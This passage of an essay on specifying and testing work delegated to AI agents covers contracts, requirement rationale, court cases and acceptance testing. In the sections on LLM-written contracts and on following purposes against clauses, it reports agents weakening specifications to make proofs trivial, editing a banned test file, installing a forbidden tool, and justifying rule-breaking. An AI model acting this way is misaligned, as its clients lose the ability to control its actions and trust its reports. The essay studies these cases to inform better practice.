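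A contract also can't make people keep their side of it. Navarro and colleagues describe TCAS, which warns airline pilots of a possible collision and advises them how to avoid it. About four years after the original specification, experts discovered during trials on commercial flights that the design didn't properly handle cases where the other aircraft's pilot ignores the advice. The engineers had to let TCAS reverse its advice, and some of the errors this change introduced took years to find and fix.

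### Contracts written by language models

The main objection to contracts would be much weaker if agents could write good ones with little effort. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DafnyCOMP, a benchmark built to measure this. It contains 400 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each program joins two to five functions, and in 300 of them the functions form a chain, where the output of one becomes the input of the next. The researchers started from programs that the verifier had accepted, removed the contracts, and asked models to write them again.

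On the chains, the best model produced a verified program for 2% of the tasks in eight attempts, and most models stayed below 1%. The same models verified over 58% of programs on earlier single-function benchmarks. If they succeeded on each function independently at that rate, they would verify about 20% of three-function programs and 7% of five-function ones, so the larger number of functions doesn't explain the whole drop. Harder functions may explain some of it. Xu and colleagues say in the first version of the paper (2025) that they chose functions from roughly the most complex 30% of their source.

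The most common type of failure in that version was a contract that was strong enough for its own function but too weak for the next one. In one case, a function correctly added up the digits of a number, but its contract did not guarantee that the sum was non-negative. The next function required a non-negative input, so the verifier rejected the program. This mistake is much safer than the clinic's, because it blocked a correct program instead of letting a faulty one through.

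These results probably no longer reflect what models can do. The first version tested models such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and o4-mini. In *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025), which covers proofs about system software written in Rust, o4-mini completed 17% of the tasks and the strongest model 94% with the same simple setup. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together solved 98.2% of 110 moderately complex Dafny programs, in two attempts on average. Like many newer systems, the one in that paper revised its work after failed attempts. Neither result measures contracts across chains of functions, so it is unclear how far current models have closed that gap.

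A verified program can also have contracts that guarantee too little. *SkillForge* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) forbids its model to change the specification while writing the code, because models commonly weaken a guarantee to make the proof trivial. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* instead checks the contracts against concrete test cases. The tests exposed all the defective specifications in its experiments, though a few cases needed extra tests that the program was supposed to fail.

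Li and Song tried having a model write and check contracts in ordinary language. Their system looks for memory errors in C programs, such as using memory after the program has released it. It starts with the functions that call no others and works upwards, so each function's contract is ready before the model examines its callers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the system found 1,262 faulty cases and missed four, but it raised 354 false alarms. CPAchecker, a conventional verifier, gave no wrong answers and left 247 cases undecided. A client could use the model to find errors, but a pass from the model doesn't prove that there are none.

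Li and Song also compared this method with giving a model the whole program at once. A small Qwen model missed 97 faulty cases with contracts and 218 with the whole program, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite missed 113 with contracts and 65 with the whole program. Contracts let a model concentrate on one function at a time, but a mistake in one contract can mislead the model about every function that relies on it.

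## Purposes that no requirement states

Contracts between parts help only with goals that somebody has written down. The fifth premise is that the written goal is what the client needs, and it can be false even when the other four are true.

Suppose the clinic's page now frees cancelled slots, and the clinic adds a seventh clause: "The page shall refuse a cancellation less than 24 hours before the appointment." The reminder clause requires only that reminders go out "the day before", so the agent has set the reminder job to run at six in the evening. The clinic is open from nine to five, so by then every appointment the next day is less than 24 hours away. A patient who reads the reminder and realizes they can't come is too late to cancel. The patient still holds the slot, so nobody else can book it, and the doctor has another empty appointment.

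The page satisfies all seven clauses. It also achieves the written goal, because patients can book any appointment that nobody else holds. But the clinic wanted fewer empty appointments, and two of the clauses together keep appointments empty.

### Where the reason for a clause goes

The rules for writing individual requirements can make this kind of fault harder to notice. Under Rule R20 in INCOSE's guide, engineers should avoid phrases that give a requirement's purpose, which often begin with "in order to", "so that" or "thus allowing". In its example, a subsystem must display the name of each item "so that the Operator can confirm that it is the correct Item". INCOSE moves that phrase from the requirement to a separate field, the *rationale attribute*.

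INCOSE says that a requirement's purpose is useful to readers and should stay with the requirement, but outside its wording. Elsewhere, the guide discusses a clause that requires a control unit to cut the power when the water in a boiler passes 85 °C. The reason might be that the boiler could otherwise explode, and INCOSE calls that reason the real requirement. Similarly, a ban on mercury may reflect a concern about toxic materials in general. In that case, a product that used cadmium instead would pass the check but defeat the purpose.

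The problem arises when a client gives an agent the requirements without the rationale field. An agent told only to display each item's name might cut long names to 20 characters. Two pumps whose names differ only at the end would then look identical, and the operator couldn't tell them apart. The clinic's agent had no reason to prefer one hour over another for its reminders. If the clause had included the rationale "so that patients who can't come cancel while somebody else can still take the time", the agent could have seen that the hour mattered.

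### Three ways to keep the purpose

The simplest way to state a purpose is to write a reason beside each clause, as INCOSE and Volere recommend. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* gives the same advice for language models. Instead of "NEVER use ellipses", it suggests explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the response aloud and can't pronounce them. An earlier version adds that the model can generalize from the explanation, so it might also avoid other unpronounceable symbols, which the rule alone allows.

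*Think Before You Act* (2026) argues that agents comply more consistently with rules that include a rationale, but it relies partly on research about people, which may not carry over to language models. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) offers more direct evidence from an agent that had to decide which contacts in a database were eligible for marketing. When its instructions specified the purpose, the agent refused to count ambiguous records as eligible, such as those with a blank consent field, and it argued for this in 108 passages across 30 runs. The paper concludes that the agent was capable of good judgement throughout, but that its judgement was decisive only where somebody had specified the purpose. In one run the agent also excluded three records marked as consented because they had no consent date. This was stricter than its instructions, and a client might or might not have wanted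 it.

A reason written beside one clause doesn't show which other clauses serve the same purpose. Goal models such as KAOS link clauses to the goals they serve, and an analyst can follow the links upwards by asking "why". In the nuclear plant that van Lamsweerde and Letier describe, the emergency cooling signal must be on if and only if the water pressure is low, because low pressure indicates a loss of coolant. But another goal forbids the signal during normal start-up, when the pressure can also be low. Van Lamsweerde and Letier resolve the conflict by adding an exception to the first goal, presumably because low pressure during start-up doesn't mean that coolant has escaped. A goal model for the clinic would put the reminder and the 24-hour limit under the same goal, where an analyst could see that the reminder comes too late.

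*Intent Specifications* (Leveson, 2000) introduced a way to organize a whole specification by purpose. *Semantic Decoupling* (Navarro, Leveson and Lundqvist, 2010) explains that each level of an ordinary specification describes what the system does and the next level describes how, but readers can't work out why from either. An intent specification has seven levels, and each gives the reasons for the one below it.

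| Level | What it might contain for the clinic |
|---|---|
| 0. Management | The contract and the delivery date |
| 1. System purpose | Fewer empty appointments |
| 2. Design principles | Reminders prompt patients to cancel while others can still book |
| 3. Behaviour seen from outside | When the page sends reminders and accepts cancellations |
| 4. Design | The tables of slots and bookings |
| 5. Physical form | The code |
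| 6. Operation | Records of cancellations and empty appointments |

One level of an intent specification for TCAS, the collision warning system, might refer to an aircraft being "on the ground". The level above would define that phrase, which is surprisingly hard to do, and explain why the engineers chose that definition. The clinic needed a similar definition of "free", with the reasons for choosing it.

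Navarro and colleagues consider goals only part of the rationale for a design. They also want engineers to record the reason for each decision when they make it, because asking "why" afterwards is unlikely to work on a large project once people have left. The problem is worse with agents, because a new session may start with only the files from the last one.

Someone still has to write all this down. Hillman (2024) said in a talk for INCOSE that previous attempts to capture design intent or rationale had not been successful, but Navarro and colleagues report that many aeronautical and space projects have used intent specifications successfully. Teams may be more willing to do the writing when a mistake can kill people. For a booking page, one sentence of rationale per clause is more realistic.

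### Lists without a story

Agile software teams often work from a backlog, or list, of *user stories*, which are short descriptions of things a user wants to do. In the post *The new user story backlog is a map*, Patton (2008) objects to keeping the stories as a flat list in the order the team will build them. He compares a project to a tree, with the goals as the trunk, the users as the large branches, the capabilities they need as the twigs and the stories as the leaves. Making a flat backlog is like pulling off the leaves, putting them in a bag and cutting down the tree, which leaves what he calls "a bag of context-free mulch".

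Patton's alternative is a *story map*. Large activities, such as "managing email", go across the top in the order someone would explain the system. Smaller tasks, such as "send message" and "delete message", go below them. Many teams discard a large story once they have broken it into small ones, but Patton keeps it because it provides the context. He then talks through the map with users, who often point out missing steps.

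The map also affects what a team builds first. Patton doesn't let clients rank the top row, since asking whether a car's engine matters more than its brakes makes no sense. The team builds a basic version of every activity before improving any of them, so it has a crude but complete system early.

A clinic that mapped the activity "give up an appointment" would probably put "cancel", "slot reopens" and "another patient books it" side by side. This would have helped with the original fault, but it would help less with the 24-hour limit, because a map of what patients do doesn't record why the clinic wants them to do it unless somebody adds the goals. Patton's evidence is his own experience, and he jokes that he is in danger of seeing the method as a silver bullet.

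### Two contractors who followed their instructions

Courts have long dealt with work that follows the client's instructions and fails anyway. One British case concerns the foundations of two offshore wind farms at Robin Rigg, in the Solway Firth. The energy company E.ON required its contractor, MT Højgaard, to follow J101, a standard from the certification agency Det Norske Veritas. Neuberger (2017) gave the UK Supreme Court's reasons in *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East*.

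In each foundation, grout joined a steel section of about 120 tonnes to a pile in the seabed. J101 had an equation for the strength of that joint, but one value in it, for the roughness of the steel, was wrong by a factor of about ten, so the equation greatly overestimated the strength. The contractor calculated that the joints had capacity to spare, so it left out the shear keys, ridges that would have strengthened them. Det Norske Veritas approved the design. The contractor finished in February 2009, and in April 2010 the steel sections began to slide down the piles. Repairs cost €26.25 million.

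The trial judge found that the contractor had not been negligent but was still liable. The Court of Appeal overturned the liability, and the Supreme Court unanimously restored it, as UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2017) reports. E.ON's technical requirements stated that the design "shall ensure a lifetime of 20 years in every aspect without planned replacement". They were also expressly minimum requirements, and the contractor was responsible for identifying where the work needed stricter ones. Neuberger therefore found no contradiction between the J101 standard and the 20-year lifetime. The contractor could have satisfied both by assuming smoother steel than J101 did.

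More generally, Neuberger wrote, courts tend to hold contractors to an agreed result even if the client specified or approved the design. In a Scottish case from 1885, shipbuilders had agreed to build a ship to an approved model and to make it carry 1,800 tons. They argued that no ship built to that model could carry so much, but they still had to pay damages. Neuberger acknowledged that under some contracts, the agreed result applies only to the parts of the design that the client left open.

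The US Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *United States v. Spearin* (1918). Spearin had agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800. The government's plans required him to move a sewer that crossed the site, and prescribed its new position, size and materials. He followed the plans, and the government accepted the sewer. About a year later, heavy rain at high tide burst it and flooded the excavation. The cause was a dam in a connecting sewer. Neither side had known about the dam, and none of the plans showed it. Government officials knew that the sewers had overflowed before, but nobody had told Spearin.

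Spearin refused to continue unless the government took responsibility for the damage and the remaining danger. After 15 months of investigation and correspondence, the government cancelled the contract. The US Supreme Court ruled for Spearin, holding that the government had implicitly guaranteed that a sewer built to its plans would be adequate. The contract required him to check the plans but not to judge "their adequacy to accomplish the purpose in view". American courts still apply the rule, and Go Syfert's *United States v. Spearin, 248 U.S. 132 (1918)* lists a federal appeals decision from 2025 that quotes it.

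The cases come from different legal systems, but the contracts explain much of the difference. E.ON's contract stated a result, while Spearin's prescribed how to build the sewer. The US court said Spearin might have borne the risk if the contract hadn't prescribed the new sewer.

Neither case made a contractor liable for a purpose that nobody had written down. E.ON's contract defined "fit for purpose" to include what one could "properly" infer from its written requirements, but the purpose still had to come from the text. An agent can't pay damages, so the cases are most useful to its client as advice on drafting. The client should state the result as a separate requirement and say whether the other clauses are minimums or fixed instructions.

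### Following the purpose against a clause

The courts decided who should pay after a failure. An agent that notices a conflict beforehand has to decide what to build. The argument for following the purpose is:

1. The client wrote the clause as a means to some end.
2. Where the clause defeats that end, the client has no reason to want the agent to follow it.
3. The agent should do what the client has reason to want.
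4. So where the clause defeats its end, the agent should serve the end instead.

The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, gives this some support. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that written instructions may not define the full scope of an agent's authority, and that agents have a duty to act for the benefit of the person they represent, the *principal*. Someone told to send a package overnight may choose the carrier unless the principal named one, but making a choice the principal left open is different from overriding an instruction. The American Law Institute's definition, quoted in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), requires the agent to act both on the principal's behalf and "subject to the principal's control".

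The second step of the argument is the weakest, because it holds only if the clause has a single purpose and the agent knows it. Readers could infer different purposes for the clinic's 24-hour limit, such as making patients decide early or sparing the receptionist last-minute changes.

Even if everyone agrees that the purpose is fewer empty appointments, the agent may not know which rule achieves it. Suppose ten patients a week discover less than 24 hours ahead that they can't come. All ten appointments stay empty under the limit. Without it, the ten patients cancel and others take half of the slots, leaving five empty. But dropping the limit might also lead ten more patients to cancel late who would otherwise have come. That would make 20 late cancellations and ten empty appointments again. The agent can't determine which will happen by reasoning about the clause.

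Purposes are also hard to verify. A tester can check the 24-hour limit in a minute, but it would take weeks of use to learn whether the clinic has fewer empty appointments, and the result would also depend on holidays and the weather. If the agent drops the limit to serve the purpose, it replaces a requirement the client could check at delivery with a prediction about empty appointments.

The most practical worry is that latitude gives an agent an excuse for almost any departure from its instructions. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) describes an agent with a general instruction to be resourceful and a specific one not to install a certain tool. After somebody forwarded it material that made resourcefulness more prominent, it took an ambiguous message as permission and followed the general instruction over the specific one. In a simulated purchasing job, *Why Do AI Agents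 Break Rules?* (2026) found that agents weighed the rule to use certified vendors against saving the company money. They openly justified breaking the rule, which makes such violations easier to find than hidden ones.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined coding agents whose tests contradicted the specification. The agents were told to follow the specification and that the work would be accepted when all tests passed, but not which took priority. Five of the models put the tests first. In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro edited the test file despite an explicit ban, reasoning that the ban was for "the normal case" and that this test had a bug. It was apparently right about the bug. An agent can therefore correctly understand a rule's purpose and still do what the client had explicitly forbidden.

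The best reply to this worry comes from the same study, in which the researchers found no violations in 100 episodes at each level of pressure after they clarified the instruction. So a client can tell an agent the purpose without permitting it to override clauses, if the instructions state which has priority.

The people responsible for a system can also authorize departures from literal commands in advance. In the nuclear plant, an operator who blocks the emergency cooling at high water pressure must be making a mistake, because the pressure is never that high during normal start-up or cool-down. Van Lamsweerde and Letier have the software ignore the operator in that case. Engineers have already decided when the software may do this and can test that it does so only then.

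The agent can stop and ask about conflicts that nobody foresaw. Spearin's contract required him to notify the engineer in charge promptly of any discrepancies he found in the plans, and when the sewer burst, he reported the danger instead of quietly building a different sewer. Asking took him a long time because the government wouldn't accept responsibility. An agent's question usually takes the client much less time, though having to answer 50 of them may defeat the purpose of delegating. The agent can ask fewer questions by first looking for a solution that satisfies both the clauses and the purpose, as MT Højgaard could have done.

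The clinic's agent could find such a solution for the reminders by running the job at seven in the morning instead of six in the evening, still on the day before the appointment. A patient with a nine o'clock appointment would then have two hours to cancel, and one with a four o'clock appointment would have nine. The agent doesn't need permission for this, because no clause specifies the hour.

This doesn't help a patient who wakes up ill on the day. The page still rejects the cancellation, and the slot stays empty when someone else might have taken it. Here the clause conflicts with its apparent purpose, and only the clinic knows why it wanted the limit. The agent should leave the limit in place, finish the rest of the page and ask whether a patient who can't come may give up a slot at short notice. The clinic might decide to accept late cancellations and charge a fee. That would free the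 slots and still give patients a reason to cancel early, but the agent shouldn't add a fee based on a guess about the clinic's purpose.

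## Tests and judgments of the whole deliverable

The clinic can answer the agent's question about late cancellations, but its answer will only add another requirement. Somebody has to use the finished page or judge it as a whole to learn whether it serves its purpose.

### Scenarios, trials and verdicts

A holistic acceptance test can take several forms, which catch different faults.

| Kind of test | At the clinic | What decides the result |
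|---|---|---|
| End-to-end scenario | A tester plays one patient who cancels and another who wants the slot | Whether each step turns out as the story requires |
| Trial by users | The receptionist and some patients use the page for a week | How full the diary is, and what the users complain about |
| Expert's verdict | An experienced programmer reads the code and tries the page | Whether the expert would put it into service, or pay for it |

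A scenario takes minutes and anyone can repeat it, but it covers only a story someone thought of. A trial also covers events nobody planned for, such as two patients picking the same slot at the same moment, but it takes longer and any faults affect real patients. An expert can notice faults that a week of use would not reveal, such as code that the next programmer can't safely change. But the expert isn't the client and may reject a page over something the clinic would never care about.

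### What makes a good scenario

Cem Kaner's *Scenario Testing*, a tutorial for software testers, defines a scenario as a coherent story about how someone uses or tries to use a program. People at the company should believe the story will happen, and it should involve a complex use of the program. If the program fails, somebody with influence should want it fixed. The tester should be able to tell easily whether it failed.

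The clinic could have used this one:

> A patient with an appointment at ten on Thursday learns on Monday that she has to travel, so she cancels it. An hour later a man with an earache looks for the first free appointment that week, finds Thursday at ten and books it. On Wednesday he gets a reminder and she doesn't, and on Thursday the doctor sees him at ten.

The page the clinic first received fails at the second sentence. The story doesn't mention tables or slots marked as taken, so the receptionist could have written it.

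Kaner lists 16 ways to find such stories. One is to write the life history of an object in the system, from its creation to its disposal. For example, the clinic adds a slot, a patient books it and then cancels, another patient books it, and the doctor sees that patient. Another way is to list the benefits the product should bring and devise a task that checks each from start to finish. This only works if somebody has written the benefits down.

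Testers can also combine features mechanically, as in the pairwise tests that Kuhn and colleagues studied, or choose combinations that seem likely to fail. Kaner prefers stories for showing whether the product is worth having. A composition test like those in SpecBench can expose a real fault even if it doesn't match anything a user wants.

In a second story, a patient reads the evening reminder, tries to cancel and runs into the 24-hour limit. Every correct test of a single clause would pass, but anyone who acted out the story would ask whether the clinic wanted this. Kaner expects good scenarios to reopen old discussions about requirements in this way. The tester only has to raise a concern that the client finds credible, not decide what the page should do.

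### Single features first

Kaner also advises testing each feature by itself before running complex scenarios, because a scenario stops at the first broken feature. Once somebody fixes that feature, the scenario stops again at the next broken one.

Suppose a scenario uses five features, and each has a fault that blocks the rest of the scenario. Each run can reveal only one fault, so the tester needs five repairs and six runs to reach the end. Five isolated tests would find all the faults in one round. A delivery loop that has three rounds and tests only with the scenario would end before reaching the fourth fault.

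Kaner gives the same order more precisely in *Pattern*. The tester runs a scenario only after checking every feature it will use and finding no fault that would block it. The tester can then ask whether the program is any good, having already established that it isn't obviously bad. Kaner recommends simpler techniques for simpler faults, such as a feature that doesn't work at all.

He also says that scenarios can leave much of the program untested, and he often hears of scenario-based testing efforts that ran only 30% of the lines of code. Testers also miss failures that happen in front of them. He cites a set of tests that Glenford Myers described in *The Art of Software Testing*, where 35% of the bugs that users later reported had shown up in a test, but the tester hadn't noticed or hadn't understood what the failure meant. The clinic's tester could easily make this mistake by checking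 that the man gets his reminder and forgetting to check that the woman gets none.

A scenario also becomes less useful with repetition, because the team soon learns what it can reveal about the design. Kaner suggests using single-feature tests to check that old functions still work, and new scenarios to look for new faults, unless a team can automate much of the writing and judging of scenarios. Many teams may now be able to do so with agents.

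### Changes that pass the tests but not the review

Most of the evidence on expert verdicts comes from software projects, where a maintainer decides whether to *merge* a proposed change (add it to the shared code). *Research Update* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared tests with a review of the whole change. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues (requests for a fix or a feature) from two large open-source projects. On average, 38% of its attempts passed the original developers' tests, which the agent never saw.

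METR staff then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 issues and asked whether the project could merge it without substantial extra work. They judged that none was ready, including the four that had passed every test.

| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 11 of 11 | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 10 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
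| Missing or poor documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 8 of 11 | 3 of 4 |
| Other problems with code quality | 7 of 11 | 2 of 4 |

In one attempt METR describes, the agent added a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. It did the same thing as the human version, but it was longer, didn't use a helper function the project already had, and lacked adequate tests and documentation. METR guessed that a person would need 15 minutes to fix it. The average for attempts that passed the tests was 26 minutes, compared with the 1.3 hours the original developers typically spent on an issue.

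So only one of the four passing attempts was broken in the way that matters most to a user. Most of the other problems could have been written as clauses, such as "the change includes documentation". The result is stronger evidence that these tests covered too little than that no list of single checks could cover enough. The sample is also tiny, the reviewers didn't maintain the projects, and both projects have unusually high standards.

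METR (2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale with the projects' own maintainers. It drew on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues that uses tests to decide whether an agent has succeeded. Four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change.

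The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats 68% as the highest acceptance rate one could expect and divides each model's rate by it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have refused about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests.

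METR doesn't conclude that agents can't produce mergeable work. Each model had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which human developers usually get. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, and some may have recognized the human changes. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, the most common problem in the earlier study, which made the review easier to pass.

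### Broken function and poor style

The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal: the change didn't solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was too low. How common each reason was varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more changes that passed even though their core function was wrong. Most of Claude Opus 4's improvement came from changes that would have failed the tests but now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on that quality, and GPT-5's changes were lower in quality than those of the Anthropic models.

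The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* emphasizes that many of the rejections were for functional errors. Those cases are the closest match to the clinic's, because the change passed its tests but didn't do its job. Rejections for code quality are different, because a booking page with ugly code would still fill the doctor's diary, although it might be harder to change later.

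Maintainers may have refused some changes out of fussiness about details, but that can't explain most of the gap between their decisions and the test results. To check this, METR also asked them how far each change had got towards being mergeable, and counted anything above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human changes reached that level, but the models' scores were still only about half their test scores.

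### Writing the verdict down in advance

Lu, who works at the coding company Cognition, and colleagues tried to turn such verdicts into criteria that a program can apply (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Over 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects and decided what a change would need before they would merge it. Each criterion is either a *blocker*, which a maintainer would insist on, or a lesser sign of quality. A change that misses any blocker scores zero. Any other change gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

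One task asks for a function that prints warnings, and for the whole codebase to use it. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text either way, but if somebody later changed where the function sends its output, these warnings would be split between two places. The blockers required the whole warning to go through the function, so the change failed.

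No user could have found this fault in a trial, and no scenario with today's code would expose it. But it is more than a matter of taste, because the maintainer knew how the project was likely to change and wrote that knowledge into a criterion that anyone can now check.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria than version 1.1. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and the next best model, Grok 4.7, 28.6%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

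These scores don't measure the share of changes a maintainer would merge. A failed attempt scores zero and a passing one scores at most 100%, so Opus 5.5 must have cleared every blocker in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and probably in more. Clearing the blockers also shows only that the change met the criteria a maintainer had thought of.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI introduced in October 2025, instead measures whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's work as paid work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, including animations, architectural designs and games. Human evaluators judge the agent's files by comparing them with the freelancer's. In the first results, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Common problems included corrupt files, missing parts and amateurish work, so a low score can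 reflect both broken deliverables and poor-quality ones. Because those agents are more than a year old, the figure is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

### How errors in the verdicts add up

The first premise of the argument from clauses to goal is that each pass verdict is correct. This becomes harder to satisfy as the list grows. Suppose a grader is right about each clause 97% of the time, independently of its other verdicts. The chance that it is right about all 30 clauses on a list is:

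> 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40

In the other 60% of cases, at least one verdict is wrong. The effect on the client depends on what is wrong with the deliverable. The table compares a client who accepts only if all 30 clauses pass with one who relies on a single overall verdict, assumed to be right 90% of the time.

| The deliverable | Chance of acceptance on 30 clause verdicts | Chance of acceptance on one overall verdict |
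|---|---|---|
| Meets every clause and works as a whole | 40% | 90% |
| Misses one clause that matters | 1.2% | 10% |
| Meets every clause but fails as a whole | 40% | 10% |

The long list errs mostly by rejecting good work. It seldom accepts work with a fault that one of the clauses covers, because the grader would have to be wrong about that clause and right about the other 29. In the last row, however, the list accepts a useless deliverable in the 40% of cases where every verdict is correct, so more careful grading would make acceptance more likely. The overall judge's 10% in that row is an assumption too, and a judge who looks only at the list would do no better than the list.

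Repeated grading gives a covered fault more chances to pass. If an agent resubmitted the same work for 20 rounds, and the grader's errors were independent in each round, the 1.2% would rise to about 22%.

Real errors are rarely independent. At one extreme, the grader's errors on all 30 clauses fall on the same 3% of deliverables, and all 30 verdicts are right for the other 97%. At the other extreme, no two errors fall on the same deliverable, so the errors affect 90% of deliverables (30 × 3%) and all 30 verdicts are right for only 10%.

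Something in between is more realistic. Suppose 90% of deliverables are easy to grade, with each verdict right 99.5% of the time, and 10% are hard, with each verdict right only 74.5% of the time. The average accuracy is still 97%, but the grader gets all 30 verdicts right in about 77% of cases and makes between seven and eight errors on average on a hard deliverable. Correlation therefore makes an error-free set of verdicts more likely, but the bad sets contain many more errors.

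One cause of correlated errors is a shared misreading. A grader that read "free" as narrowly as the clinic's agent did would repeat the mistake in every test that involved a free slot. Running that grader again, or adding a second one with the same instructions, wouldn't help much.

An average over the clauses hides a fatal failure even when every clause is judged correctly. A booking page that never saves a booking might meet 29 of 30 clauses and score 97%, while a page that takes bookings correctly but gets three colours slightly wrong would meet 27 and score 90%. A client who ranked them by score would choose the page that can't take bookings. Giving the important clause more weight reduces the problem, but enough small successes can still outweigh it. Making that clause a *gate* prevents this, because a deliverable that fails a gate is rejected whatever its other scores. The blockers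 in FrontierCode are gates.

### What a judge should take apart

A client could also have a language model judge the deliverable against the specification, but would have to decide whether the model should do this in one go or piece by piece. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) compared four ways to judge answers to questions. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decides whether the reference fully supports, partly supports or doesn't support the candidate. A candidate that is correct but incomplete counts as partly supported.

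The differences were largest on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers must cover several interpretations. The figures are the shares of verdicts that matched Zhang's labels.

| What the judge does | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the candidate into claims and checks each against the reference | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| Judges the candidate as a whole, using a rubric that mentions completeness | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
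| Splits the reference into claims and checks that the candidate covers each | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
| Splits both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

Splitting the candidate answer into claims works badly here because the judge never lists what is missing. It can confirm every claim in half an answer and call the answer fully supported. GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the candidate, but 87% when it split the reference. The first instructions for splitting the candidate didn't mention completeness, so Zhang tested instructions that did on a smaller sample. The overall rubric still did better.

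On QAMPARI, whose questions have long lists of answers, the overall rubric and the split reference were both right at least 99% of the time, and splitting the candidate was again the weakest. On TruthfulQA, however, splitting the candidate did at least as well as the overall rubric for every judge. The wrong answers in TruthfulQA are common misconceptions, so the error is in the candidate and will appear in a list of its claims.

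Checking a deliverable clause by clause most resembles splitting the reference, since the specification corresponds to the reference answer. Splitting the reference was the best method on ASQA, so the word "atomic" in the paper's title doesn't mean that Zhang found checklists of requirements to be weak. Splitting the candidate is more like checking that each button on the finished page works, which would miss any button the agent forgot to add.

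In this experiment, though, the reference contained everything that earned credit in the labels. The clinic's list omitted the rule that patients with cancelled appointments should get no reminder, so a judge who split that list perfectly would find nothing missing.

The labels also favour splitting the reference, the method that won. Every fully supported candidate was an exact copy of the reference, and the incomplete ones on ASQA contained half of the benchmark's answers. A judge that splits the reference and looks for each piece is nearly reversing the procedure that made the labels. When Zhang personally labelled 60 answers by a looser standard, the order reversed, with splitting the candidate first for all three judges and splitting the reference last. For example, Zhang counted an answer as supported when it gave the correct date for the ratification of the Thirteenth Amendment but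 not the date when Congress passed it. The methods differed by only a few answers in this small sample, and nobody else checked the labels.

Splitting the reference was also too strict on answers that models had written themselves. It accepted only 16% to 38% of the full answers, although some of those may have been incomplete. None of this work involved software or any other large deliverable, so the methods may rank differently on those. The reason that splitting the candidate misses omissions probably still applies.

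### Short tasks, where the two methods agree

In *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026), judging the parts and judging the whole gave almost the same result. Agents carried out 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone belonging to a fictional person. In one task, the agent must find the person's latest restaurant order, the matching credit card charge and the emailed receipt, then note any difference in price. A language model judged each run as a whole. Jang and colleagues also graded the runs on lists of criteria, which averaged 8.4 per task.

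The share of tasks on which an agent met every criterion differed from the share it passed overall by about 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points. For tasks this short, a careful list of criteria can apparently cover most of what success requires. People had carried out every task by hand and corrected criteria that referred to things the agent couldn't reach, so these lists were better than most clients' first attempts.

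The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Two rates can match even if the methods disagree about individual tasks. Both methods also used the same stated task as their standard, so neither would detect a failure to serve a purpose that the task left out. The errors also don't seem independent. If each criterion verdict were right 97% of the time, independently of the rest, a true pass rate of 52% would be measured as about 40% when every criterion had to pass. The actual difference was far smaller, so either the criterion verdicts were more than 97% accurate or their errors tended to fall on the same deliverables.

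The average score was again much higher than the pass rate. With access to a text description of the screen, Claude Opus 4.6 met 81% of the criteria on average but passed 52% of the tasks.

Jang and colleagues also tried having the judge look at each screenshot separately and count a criterion as met if any one screenshot satisfied it. Compared with human graders, this version wrongly credited 188 criteria, while the judge that saw the whole run wrongly credited 79. If an agent adds an item to an order and later removes it, one screenshot will satisfy the criterion even though the agent has failed the task. The clinic's tests had the same weakness, because each accepted a clause that was satisfied at a single moment.

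### Objections to judging the whole

A scenario needs only the features in its own story, so a team can follow Kaner's advice to test single features first without leaving every test of the whole until the end, when faults are expensive to fix. The clinic could try the earache scenario as soon as booking, cancelling, listing and reminders work, even if the confirmation emails don't exist yet. It can write the story before any work begins, and an agent that has read the story is less likely to introduce the fault. Trials are harder to run early because people won't rely on half a product.

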